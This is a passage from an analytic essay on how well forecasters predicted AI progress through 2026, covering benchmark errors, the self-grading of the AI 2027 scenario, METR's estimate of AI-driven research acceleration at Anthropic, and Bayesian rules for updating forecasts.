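Five of the six forecasts for benchmarks with starting scores below 50% were too low, and two of the three for benchmarks that started above 50% were too high. This fits the explanation, but the pattern is partly due to the 100% limit on scores, since a score that starts at 68% can't beat a forecast of improvement by 38 points.

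Log-odds straighten out an S-shaped curve, so they allow a better test of whether linear thinking explains the forecasting errors. In the first year, MATH scores rose 7.5 times as much as Hypermind's forecasters expected when measured in percentage points, and 3.9 times as much in log-odds. For MMLU, the ratio is about 1.9 on either scale. Linear thinking can therefore explain part of the error on MATH but almost none of the error on MMLU. Some respondents who overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores argued that the scores were on the steep part of an S-shaped curve. Revenue has no maximum, and many people who forecast it were already thinking in multiples.

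Forecasters may also have looked too far back when they estimated the trend. The LEAP experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implies that METR's time horizon would double every 216 days, very close to the 212-day doubling time from 2019 to 2025. At the 118-day doubling time since 2024, it would have reached about 6.7 hours by the end of the year. (Both doubling times are for the time horizon at 50% success, but the 80% time horizon has grown at a similar rate.) Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster trend would last, so a forecast between the two was reasonable then. By April 2026, there was another year of data.

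The tournament's forecasts of spending show the same pattern in a more extreme form. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* compares them with estimates by Epoch. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run of 2024 was $35 million, less than the $60 million that Epoch estimated for 2023. Superforecasters expected spending to grow by at most 11% a year and experts by at most 19.5%, while Epoch's range started at 34%. Participants with low forecasts argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years. The experts' forecasts were much higher at first, but they lowered them after discussion.

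Trends are still useful to forecasters. Continuing the trend beat most individuals in the tournament, and Epoch AI found that many people who underestimated Cybench scores had not used a trend, arguing instead that the benchmark looked hard. Choosing how many years to include is difficult, because a shorter period gives a more current trend but relies on fewer results.

The third explanation is that forecasters expected companies to withhold some results. Many respondents to AI Digest's survey thought that laboratories would avoid reporting high Cybench scores, because a system that is good at breaking into computers attracts scrutiny. They also doubted that OpenAI would admit to greater weapons risks. A forecaster who thinks this way can expect fast progress and still forecast a low score, since only published results count. But the outdated starting score accounts for about half of the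 Cybench error, and respondents gave a 60% chance to a higher cybersecurity rating despite the same doubts. Laboratories also had no comparable reason to hide good results on MATH or MMLU, where Hypermind's forecasters made some of the largest errors.

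## Forecasters who graded their own predictions

In the contests and surveys, the organisers wrote the questions and looked up the answers. Individual forecasters often do both themselves. They know what they meant by a prediction and can explain why it failed, but they also decide how to interpret its wording.

The most detailed attempt concerns *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the scenario's authors compared their predictions with what had happened by the end of 2025. They found that the numerical predictions were coming true at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of the descriptive ones were on schedule.

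### The pace ratio of one prediction

When reality has reached a predicted level, the pace ratio is the time the scenario allowed divided by the time reality took. OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when *AI 2027* appeared. The scenario had valuations of $500 billion by June 2025, and OpenAI's was at that level in October. In whole months, the ratio is

$$\frac{\text{April to June}}{\text{April to October}} = \frac{2}{6} \approx 0.33.$$

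The project's own figure was 44%. Counting from April 1 to June 30 would give three months and a ratio of about 50%, so the result depends a good deal on exact dates over such short periods.

If AI hasn't reached the predicted level by the deadline, one can divide the actual gain by the predicted gain. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to only 74.5%. That is a gain of 2.5 points out of the predicted 13, a ratio of 0.19 (or 0.16 if the gains are measured in log-odds).

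Both methods assume that everyone agrees what the prediction was. For METR's 80% time horizon, the project reported that AI was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on its published graph, which contained an error. The first ratio is the fairer test of what the forecasters believed, and the second of what they told their readers.

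### Averaging fifteen ratios

The authors graded 15 numerical predictions. A few very low ratios pulled the mean down to 75%, below the median of 84%. Seven of the predictions concerned computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. The authors thought this gave computing power too much weight, since they were much less sure what AI would be able to do with a given amount of it. They therefore averaged the ratios within each category and then combined the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the kind of average.

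The effect is easy to reproduce. If all seven predictions about computing power had a ratio of exactly 1, the other eight must have averaged about 0.53 to produce an overall mean of 0.75:

$$\frac{7 \times 1 + 8 \times 0.53}{15} \approx 0.75.$$

Now let computing power be one of five equally weighted categories, with the other four each averaging 0.53. The result falls to

$$\frac{1 + 4 \times 0.53}{5} \approx 0.62,$$

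although no single ratio has changed. The authors' reason for preferring categories is sensible, and they chose the figure that made their scenario look less accurate. They also gave the others, so a reader who cares more about computing power can use 75% or 84%.

Plain averages of ratios have another weakness. If one prediction comes true at half speed and another at double speed, the average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, which suggests that AI is ahead of schedule. Averaging the logarithms and converting the result back to a ratio gives 1, which means on schedule.

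### Why AI's speed-up of research scored 17%

One of the lowest ratios was for uplift, the authors' term for how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research. Nobody can observe this directly. The authors wrote *AI 2027* before METR published a randomised trial in which open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. The authors later lowered their estimate of what uplift had been in early 2025, and their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their old estimate for the start.

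The pace ratio depends on which starting estimate is used, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the scenario said that AI made research 14% faster in April and would make it 26% faster by December, a gain of 12 points. The forecasters then decide that the true figures were 4% in April and 16% in December. Measured from the revised 4%, AI gained the predicted 12 points, so the ratio is 12/12, or 100%. But measured from the original 14%, it gained only 2 points, so the ratio is 2/12, or 17%.

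The newsletter Second Thoughts took the 17% to mean that uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and argued that uplift was the scenario's most important component. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, replied in the comments that uplift had risen about as steeply as expected, but from a lower starting point. His co-author Eli Lifland added that the figure described the pace, not the level. He wrote "17% slower", which would mean 83% of the expected pace, but he also called the number low, so he presumably meant 17%. The newsletter's author corrected the post and regretted not asking them first.

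Commenting on the project's own post, Kokotajlo said the low grade was arguably unfair to the scenario. That is true of the trend, but anyone who relied on *AI 2027* to estimate how much AI was helping researchers at the end of 2025 would have expected too much, whatever the source of the error. If the 65% total is a plain average of five categories, giving uplift a ratio of 1 instead of 0.17 would raise it to about 82%.

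### From 65% to five months ahead

The project's overall figure rose to about 75% in July 2026, and Todd put it at 70% to 90% in August. Revenue and valuation account for some of the change. Their combined grade in February was 80%, with revenue slightly ahead of the scenario and valuation well behind. By the time of the exchange on Second Thoughts, Lifland considered valuations about on trend and revenue further ahead. In September the scenario's leading company earned $38 billion a year, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

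Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This figure covers only how much AI is speeding up its own development, so it doesn't update the overall grade. November 2026 is 19 months after April 2025. If the scenario takes five months longer to reach the same point, or 24 months, the pace ratio for this one quantity is 24/19, or about 1.26.

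The claim combines two numbers from METR with the scenario. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Taking 80% of the doubling on a log scale gives

$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.74,$$

and Lifland and colleagues use 1.7. They then looked for the point in the scenario at which AI speeds up overall progress by that much.

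In February the AI Futures Project said that *AI 2027* had uplift reaching 1.9 by the end of 2026. That figure covers only software research, while the 1.7 for November covers all progress, including what comes from more computing power. Comparing them directly would wrongly suggest that 1.7 is roughly on time or slightly late. If software research contributes half of all progress, making it 1.9 times as fast raises the overall pace to only 1.45. An overall pace of 1.7 would require software research to go 2.4 times as fast. The size of the lead over the scenario therefore depends on how much of AI progress comes from software, which is also uncertain.

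The result surprised the people who announced it. Less than three months earlier, they had published forecasts from their model of AI progress, and even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. If METR's central estimate is right, the actual speedup was at least that large.

### What METR said, and what critics answered

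METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is more cautious than the claim based on it. METR spent 11 weeks on the work and interviewed about 15 employees. In the passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, METR applies the doubling only to well-specified tasks and measures it against the period from March 2024 to October 2025. It also says that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. METR attributes "a majority" of the present acceleration to AI but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

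According to Infobae's news report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that its benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration. METR thought the figure could also be too low if AI goes on to automate more of the research.

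Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The table applies METR's 80% to each figure as before.

| Estimate of the overall speed-up | Overall | Part due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest benchmark analysis | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| METR's "would not be surprised", low | 1.3 | 1.2 |
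| With other companies' models | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| METR's central estimate | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Highest benchmark analysis | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| METR's "would not be surprised", high | 3.0 | 2.4 |

The five-month lead applies to the fourth row. In the first three rows, AI-driven acceleration would be much less surprising and might be no further along than in the scenario. The third row is perhaps the least relevant, because *AI 2027* describes one leading company, not the whole industry. The 80% is a guess, and if AI caused only half of the doubling, its contribution would be a factor of 1.4.

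Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. METR's own team did not fully agree either, according to Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. Writing code 12 times as fast may not speed up research by the same amount, because experiments may still take just as long to finish.

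Other critics accept that progress sped up but doubt that AI was the cause. Before METR's report, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a larger model was a more plausible explanation than AI-driven research. Claude Mythos cost about five times as much as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times as large. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone can be read as showing one jump at Mythos in an otherwise unchanged trend. The unreleased models that METR examined continue the faster growth, which makes a single jump less likely. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Outsiders have to take its word for this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

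A reader of Second Thoughts objected to the whole exercise, arguing that *AI 2027* describes ordinary progress until early 2027 and then an enormous leap, and that the first can happen without the second. This is a good objection to using revenue or benchmark scores as evidence for the leap. It is a weaker objection to using a measured speed-up of AI research by AI, because in the scenario that speed-up leads to the leap.

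### Cotra's ten tasks

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast METR's time horizon and also chose two tasks in each of five fields. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing the harder one. Her review on Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives the status of these tasks on 13 August.

| Field | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
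|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Play Slay the Spire 2 like a top player with 50 hours' practice | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a fairly coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
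| Designing games | Make a simple visual novel with two hours of play | Probably done | Make an excellent text adventure with ten hours of play | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

The Olympiad prediction was the easiest to grade, since several AI systems got full marks in July. Pokémon took more judgement. In June, Anthropic's Fable finished one of the games in about 50 hours, which Cotra thought was close to what a ten-year-old would need. She also compared the model's computing power with a rough estimate for a child's brain, and judged that the AI had learned the game more efficiently.

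Cotra left much of the grading to Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Most rulings depended on whether anyone had already got AI to do the task, and AI models can search game shops and company demonstrations much faster than a person can. They were less reliable as judges. Fable judged it likely that AI had organised a children's party without anyone writing about it. Sol judged it unlikely, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's view. Fable also counted the four-minute film as done at first, but when Cotra asked for the best examples, the models could find only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

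She reached her overall verdict by judging one field at a time. Mathematics was clearly well ahead of her predictions, playing and designing games were a bit ahead, and logistics and video were roughly on track. From this she estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She used no formula, but her probabilities allow a rough check. By 13 August, 60% of the time between her forecast and the end of the year had passed. If each task had a constant chance of being done on any given day, the expected number done by then was

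$$5\,(1 - 0.2^{0.6}) + 5\,(1 - 0.8^{0.6}) \approx 3.7.$$

AI finished two of the tasks, probably finished a third, and beat a fourth "in spirit", so the actual number was at most about four. Had AI moved 30% to 50% faster, the expected number would have been 4.4 to 4.7. Ten tasks are too few to tell these rates of progress apart. Assuming a constant chance throughout the year is also a little unfair to Cotra, because AI improves during the year and she probably expected more of the tasks to be finished towards the end. Her verdict seems to depend mostly on how far AI exceeded her expectations in mathematics, which a count of finished tasks doesn't measure.

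### Todd's five forecasts

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed his own AI predictions along with other people's. His March 2025 article gave figures for what AI could do by the end of 2026 if trends continued. By his count, about three of these were on track and three or four were too slow. From August 2025 he also made five formal forecasts, some of them rushed, as a member of LEAP. He counts three of them as within his intervals and two as far too low.

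| Quantity | Todd's forecast | Latest figure | Todd's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% in September 2026 | Far too low |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 | Far too low |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | About 3 hours in spring 2026 | On track |
| Work tasks done with AI | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 | Within his interval |
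| Revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion in July 2026 (OpenAI and Anthropic) | Within his interval |

Two of the three successes were not yet due. His range for the time horizon was about 5 to 9 hours, so if it is 4 hours at the end of the year, he will have been too optimistic. The revenue he expected by December is more than double what the two largest companies had in July. He could already be sure of the two failures, because a record score above his forecast will still be above it in December. An early review can therefore show that a forecast was too low before it can show that one was too high. Similarly, an early review of milestones can find only those that came early.

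Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. He had often placed his forecasts halfway between the slower trend from before 2024 and the faster one since, and AI stayed on the faster one. He had also thought of benchmark scores in points, so a rise from 2% to 4% seemed equivalent to one from 10% to 12%. On a log scale, it is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

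Neither reason fully explains his worst forecast, which isn't in his tally of five. He had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by December 2027. If OpenAI's claimed solution of September 2026 holds up, his Brier score on that question is 0.86. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. A better reading of the trend lines wouldn't have corrected that belief about mathematics.

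### Greenblatt's factor of twenty

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, examined a single wrong number. He had expected AI to have a longer time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and that need no new ideas, than on METR's mixture of tasks. He had put the difference at about a factor of four. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives his new estimate of about twenty, and he thought that well over a hundred was plausible. (SWE stands for software engineering.)

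METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, measured by how long tasks take a person. A horizon four times as long would be 48 hours, or just over a working week. Twenty times as long would be 240 hours, or six working weeks, and a hundred times as long would be about seven months of full-time work.

Greenblatt's explanation is that easy checking helps AI both in training and when it does the work. Companies can train a model on easily checked tasks because a computer can mark the answers, and he had allowed for that. But he underestimated the second benefit. The model can write tests, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat this for as long as the budget lasts. It still makes bad decisions, but the tests catch many of them, and an early mistake doesn't ruin a project that lasts months.

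He tried this on two software projects that he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years. With an hour or two of written guidance and some later reminders from him, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code was low-quality. On a hard AI research task, where progress depended on choosing good ideas, it did between a few days and slightly more than a week of work, a contrast that supports his explanation.

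Outsiders can't check the figure of twenty, however, because Greenblatt did not say what the projects were and estimated for himself how long a person would have needed. His earlier factor of four is on record in a published post, but the outcome is his own judgement, and by his account it could be five times as large. The review is useful because he gives a reason for his mistake that other people can test on their own tasks.

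### Setting the questions and marking the answers

All of these forecasters chose their own questions, which affects the result. Cotra admits that she picked her ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that this also makes them easier for AI. A list of vaguer tasks, such as running a small charity well, might have shown slower progress. *AI 2027* gave numbers for benchmarks that existed in early 2025. By the end of that year, its forecasters considered harder benchmarks more important but had no predictions about them to grade.

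Vague wording gives forecasters more freedom than numbers do when they grade themselves. *AI 2027* predicted that models would be "frequently" updated instead of being trained once and left alone, and the AI Futures Project graded this as correct. A commenter had taken it to mean daily or weekly training on the latest news, and suggested a B or B-minus. Kokotajlo replied that the scenario has this kind of continual learning only in early 2027. That is a fair defence, but he gave it only after a reader raised the issue. The same commenter pointed out that companies now release their best models to the public within a month or so, while the scenario seemed to have them hold models back for much longer. Kokotajlo agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it.

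Another commenter found a possible contradiction in the grades. The scenario's late-2025 predictions are about a fictional model called Agent-1. On the project's graph, Agent-1 seemed to have an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month of work, and no real model was close to that. The commenter asked how predictions about Agent-1 could be mostly correct if Agent-1 did not exist yet. One possible answer is that the predictions describe what the model does, and real models were doing much of it. Still, a grader who compares real models with the graph will give the scenario a lower mark than one who compares them with the text, which may partly explain why the descriptive predictions scored so much better than the numerical ones.

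Forecasters also choose whether to publish a review, so published reviews may overrepresent good records. Suppose 50 forecasters have good records and 50 have poor ones. If 30 of the first group and only 10 of the second publish reviews, three-quarters of the published reviews will show good records. The reviews described here don't seem self-promotional, since the forecasters all admit substantial errors. But Cotra, Todd and Greenblatt mostly admit to having expected too little progress, which in 2026 is fairly easy to admit for someone who has been telling people to take AI seriously.

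Sceptics' forecasts more often appear in other people's reviews. Todd reports that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted AI's success in mathematics, and that Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims about AI, called the forecast "pure fantasy". If Marcus meant a probability of 1% and the recent results hold up, his Brier score would be 0.98. That is bad, but Todd's own 7% was not much better. Todd also quotes this single remark because it turned out badly, and judging Marcus fairly would take a full list of his predictions, including any warnings that came true.

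An anonymous sceptic commenting on the AI Futures Project's post made a testable forecast that AI would fall further behind the scenario every year. The project's grades have since moved in the opposite direction, but the forecast was about yearly change and less than a year has passed.

Outside graders solve some of these problems because they have less reason to be generous and can hold forecasters to what they published instead of what they meant. But they can also misunderstand a forecast, as Second Thoughts did with the 17%, so it is probably best for an outsider to make the rulings after hearing the forecaster's explanation. Outsiders should also grade the forecast before seeing the forecaster's own grade. One commenter posted a grade of 70% for *AI 2027* from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, but the model had started with the project's own grade of 65% and adjusted it, so the agreement between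 the two grades is weak evidence that either is right.

METR, an outside evaluator, reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August. After seeing Anthropic's internal data, METR concluded that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL. Readers could not have guessed the direction of this error from the public models. But Anthropic decided which parts of METR's evidence the public could see, and McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check.

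## What a surprise should change in later forecasts

Cotra, Todd and Greenblatt all changed their forecasts after finding that AI had done more than they expected. How much a surprise should change a forecast depends on how well it distinguishes between the views the forecaster thought plausible beforehand.

Suppose that Nadia gives 70% to a slow view, in which AI needs decades to take over its own development, and 30% to a fast view, in which it needs a few years. A new AI system then passes a test. On the fast view it had a 40% chance of passing, and on the slow view 10%. By Bayes' rule, her probability for the fast view becomes

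$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.4}{0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.12}{0.19} \approx 0.63.$$

How much Nadia should update depends only on the ratio of the two chances. The result was four times as likely on the fast view, so the odds on that view go from 3:7 to 12:7. If both views had given the result the same chance, she would have stayed at 30%, however surprised she was. People with short and long timelines predicted the 2025 benchmarks about equally well, so those scores gave little evidence about which timelines were right.

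### When neither view expected the result

Now suppose the fast view gave the result a 4% chance and the slow view 1%. The ratio is still four, so the formula still gives 63%. But Nadia had given the result less than a 2% chance overall, so she should now suspect that both views are wrong.

Nadia could have set aside 5% for views she hadn't thought of and split the other 95% as before. If the result had a 40% chance under such a view, that view's probability rises from 5% to 53%. The slow view falls to 17%, and the fast view ends at 30%, almost where it began. Nadia shouldn't take the 53% literally, because the 40% is invented and nobody knows how likely the result is under an unknown view. But the example shows that a very unlikely result can discredit a forecaster's whole list of possibilities without making the fastest one much more likely.

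In November 2026, METR's estimates implied a speed-up to which the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues first kept the model and discarded every simulated future that didn't match the speed-up, which is an application of Bayes' rule. In the remaining futures, the median date for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers was February 2027. But these futures all came from the model that had just failed, and filtering them couldn't correct a wrong assumption they shared. The team therefore also tried simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and looked for reasons why the model had been wrong. It reached no strong conclusions.

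### Revisions that a forecaster can see coming

If Nadia were sure that she would believe the fast view at 50% next month, she would have no reason to wait. Her probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she may hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. In the first example, the system had a 19% chance of passing the test, which would take her to 63%. If it failed, she would drop to 22%:

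$$0.19 \times 0.63 + 0.81 \times 0.22 \approx 0.30.$$

Forecasters' expected revision should be zero, but they can sometimes predict its direction. Nadia's next revision will probably be downwards, but the likely fall is small and the unlikely rise is large, so the two cancel out on average. People often shorten this principle to a rule that forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, which holds when revisions up and down would be equally large.

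The same reasoning limits how often people can expect to come around to a view they now doubt. Someone who gives the fast view a 5% probability can expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising it to 50%, because 10% of 50% is already 5%.

In his essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that people should ask how worried they will feel once they can see advanced AI up close, and worry accordingly now. A person can believe for years that AI will learn to write software and still be shaken when they see it happen.

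*Some of my predictable updates on AI*, an October 2023 forum post that mentions Carlsmith's essay, tries to put this into practice. For each topic, the author wrote down what they expected, what would surprise them and how much they should then change their mind. They expected Google's forthcoming Gemini to be about as good as GPT-4. They would become slightly more confident in short timelines if it was substantially better, and slightly less confident if it was substantially worse. They gave a 65% chance to significant interference in the 2024 American elections, but planned to change their mind very little either way, because AI was already capable of it.

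The author expected better AI agents to be alarming and was trying to "price that in now". On misuse, however, they wrote that they were on course to become a bit more worried. They should have become a bit more worried immediately, unless they also saw a small chance of being greatly reassured.

They also feared that planning their reactions might make it harder to respond properly to events they hadn't foreseen. One such event soon came up when a commenter cited a paper arguing that knowledge of laboratory procedures is not the main obstacle to biological attacks. After reading some of it, the list's author became much less certain that language models add to the danger, a change the list hadn't covered.

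### A test for too much or too little movement

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021) turned the averaging rule into a test that needs only a record of someone's probabilities. It measures uncertainty as $p(1-p)$, which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%, and movement as the square of each change in $p$. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. If $p_0$ is the probability now and $p_1$ the next one, then

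$$E\big[(p_1 - p_0)^2\big] = E\big[p_1^2\big] - p_0^2 = p_0(1-p_0) - E\big[p_1(1-p_1)\big],$$

where both steps use the fact that the average of $p_1$ is $p_0$.

Nadia's uncertainty at 30% is 0.21. It rises to 0.233 if the system passes and drops to 0.173 if it fails. The average, weighted by the probability of each result, is 0.184, which is 0.026 below her starting uncertainty. Her movement is 0.110 if the system passes and 0.006 if it fails, and its weighted average is also 0.026.

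Resolving a question removes all uncertainty about it, so if a forecaster starts at 30%, the squared changes in their forecast, including the final move to 0% or 100%, should add up to 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7) on average. Someone whose average total over many such questions is much higher is reacting too strongly to news, and a much lower one suggests they are reacting too weakly. A single question is weak evidence, because even a rational forecaster will sometimes get a run of misleading news.

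### Several revisions in the same direction

If revisions up and down are equally likely, four in a row will all go in the same direction one time in eight. Many AI forecasters have had such a run, moving their dates earlier each time, but they were mostly watching the same few systems and graphs. As with correlated questions, a hundred of these runs may provide little more evidence than one.

A long run of revisions in the same direction is normal when revisions differ in size. Someone who gives AI a 20% chance of solving a famous problem this year should lower that figure a little every month in which nothing happens, perhaps eleven times in a row. Someone who worries that AI progress will stall should likewise move their dates slightly earlier every month that it doesn't. Greenblatt describes something similar about his own forecasts in a footnote to his post for Redwood Research. He had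 expected that at some point each doubling of the time horizon would become easier than the last. He says his dates would have moved earlier even if this had begun exactly when he expected, because much of what kept them late was the chance that some factor would prove very slow.

A run of misses is better evidence of bias when the forecaster could have predicted it from information they already had. Cotra's January forecast put a continuation of the recent trend at the 83rd percentile, and Todd kept placing his forecasts between the old trend and the faster new one. Expecting a slowdown once is reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong, but a forecaster who still expects one after every miss is probably biased.

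Todd found that over 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and experts underestimated it somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He calculates that when these leaders promised something within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have been pretty accurate. This is useful evidence against dismissing company forecasts as hype, but it covers one period of fast progress, and the same adjustment might work badly in a slow one.

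### From this year's results to distant dates

In early 2026 Greenblatt raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit below 30%, or perhaps 26% on the strictest definition, according to Redwood Research. Going from 15% to 26% doubles the odds, which means he treated what he had seen as twice as likely if automation was coming by 2028 as if it wasn't. That is a fairly modest claim, given that his estimate for easily checked software tasks had just grown from four times METR's time horizon to 20 times.

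Claude Opus 4.6 beat his expectations just after Opus 4.5 had done so. He thought one such surprise would have meant little, since some new models are bound to be large jumps. He also expected companies to train models with much more computing power in 2026, and he had seen AI complete software projects that would take people months or years. A system that can find and fix its own mistakes can keep going almost indefinitely on such projects, so he thought the growth in time horizons there was already speeding up.

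Other evidence limited how much he changed his forecast. Most AI research isn't easy to check, because experiments are expensive and choosing them takes judgement, which he saw improving much more slowly than the ability to carry out tasks. He also avoided double-counting the speedup that more useful AI brings to AI research, because his previous forecast already assumed it would happen as automation came closer. He admitted that his numbers were unstable, and that just thinking about them over the previous week had moved them somewhat later.

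A small change in a measured trend can greatly shift a distant forecast date. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with an automated coder would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

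In January, late 2029 was about 46 months away. With the doubling time six weeks shorter, the same number of doublings takes about 33 months, which brings the date forward by about a year. Cutting the required time horizon to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or another six months. Together, these rough estimates give spring 2028, close to his new median, although the project's real model is more complicated. The shorter doubling time came mostly from measurements, while the lower time horizon requirement was a judgement based on how impressive Opus 4.6 seemed.

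The median wait between two milestones can also differ from the gap between their median dates. Greenblatt forecasts two milestones: AI that matters more to AI research than all the humans doing it, and AI that beats top experts at everything. His median dates for them are about 3.5 years apart, but if the first arrives before 2035, his median wait for the second is only about 1.75 years. The dates are further apart because each stage has some chance of taking very long, and these chances add up and push the later median date back. If the first milestone came tomorrow, subtracting his median dates would therefore overestimate the wait for the second.

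Cotra cautioned that being easy to specify also made her ten tasks easier for AI, and the same caution applies here. Even someone with a slow view should expect AI to do such tasks first. If Nadia had allowed for this and given the test result a 30% chance under her slow view, instead of 10%, it would have moved her only from 30% to 36%.

Results on messier work have been less impressive. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco that Andon Labs put under AI management. The AI hired baristas and found an electricity supplier, but it ordered 120 eggs for the café, which can't cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, and the shop's from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three. Most new cafés fail under human managers too, so Wiblin considers it a partial success that these businesses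 run at all.

He doesn't know whether AI is improving faster at tidy tasks or at messy ones, and calls this one of the most important open questions for predicting AI's effects. Naam argues from data on work inside OpenAI and Google that the gap between the two is growing. If he is right, a surprise on a benchmark should change forecasts of the next benchmark much more than forecasts of when AI will replace researchers. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had no clear relation to people's views on long-run risk, so it gives no reason to expect a closer connection.

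### The swings of 2025 and 2026

Forecasts of advanced AI changed direction twice within about a year.

| Period | Typical move | Evidence that people cited |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Earlier | OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 |
| Second half of 2025 | Later | Weak results outside mathematics and coding, high running costs |
| December 2025 to July 2026 | Earlier | Claude Opus 4.5 and its successors, revenue, METR's time horizons |
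| November 2026 | Earlier again | METR's report on Anthropic, new results in mathematics |

Companies had trained the reasoning models on problems with answers that a computer could check. The first move depended on the improvement carrying over to other work, as many people expected it would. Wiblin reports that it mostly didn't, so the models got better at mathematics but still couldn't reliably book a flight. Much of their improvement had also come from longer and more expensive thinking, which companies could not keep extending at the same rate. Over the year, Metaculus users' forecast date for general AI moved from July 2031 to November 2033.

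Some of the delay came from better arguments rather than new results. *AI 2027* had not accounted for improvements to AI getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Adding this factor moved its dates back by one to two years.

Wiblin explained the longer timelines in a video he recorded in January 2026, and later said it might be the worst-timed thing he had ever published. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 two months earlier, and programmers were already finding that they could leave it to do substantial projects alone. By July, Wiblin had brought his dates forward by about a year. He listed five developments that pointed to earlier dates and one, the messy tasks, that pointed to later ones. He gave no weight to the impressive growth in METR's time horizons because it had continued as he expected.

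One of the five corrected his January argument that AI was becoming too expensive to run. A later analysis by Redwood Research found that on METR's tasks AI still cost about 3% as much as a person, even as the tasks got longer. The move towards later dates had therefore relied partly on evidence that turned out to be weak.

Wiblin's preferred measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, had grown at a fairly steady rate since September 2024, through both changes of mood. Those changes could still have been rational, because people were also arguing about whether the trend would last. But suppose someone's probability of automated AI research by the end of 2028 went from 30% to 45%, down to 25% and back to 45%. Their total movement, the sum of the squared changes, would be 0.10. That is about half of what a rational forecaster should expect over the whole life of the question, yet they would be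 less certain than when they started. One person could have such a history through bad luck, but if most forecasters did, and on unrelated questions too, it would suggest that they were overreacting.

### How much was new in November 2026

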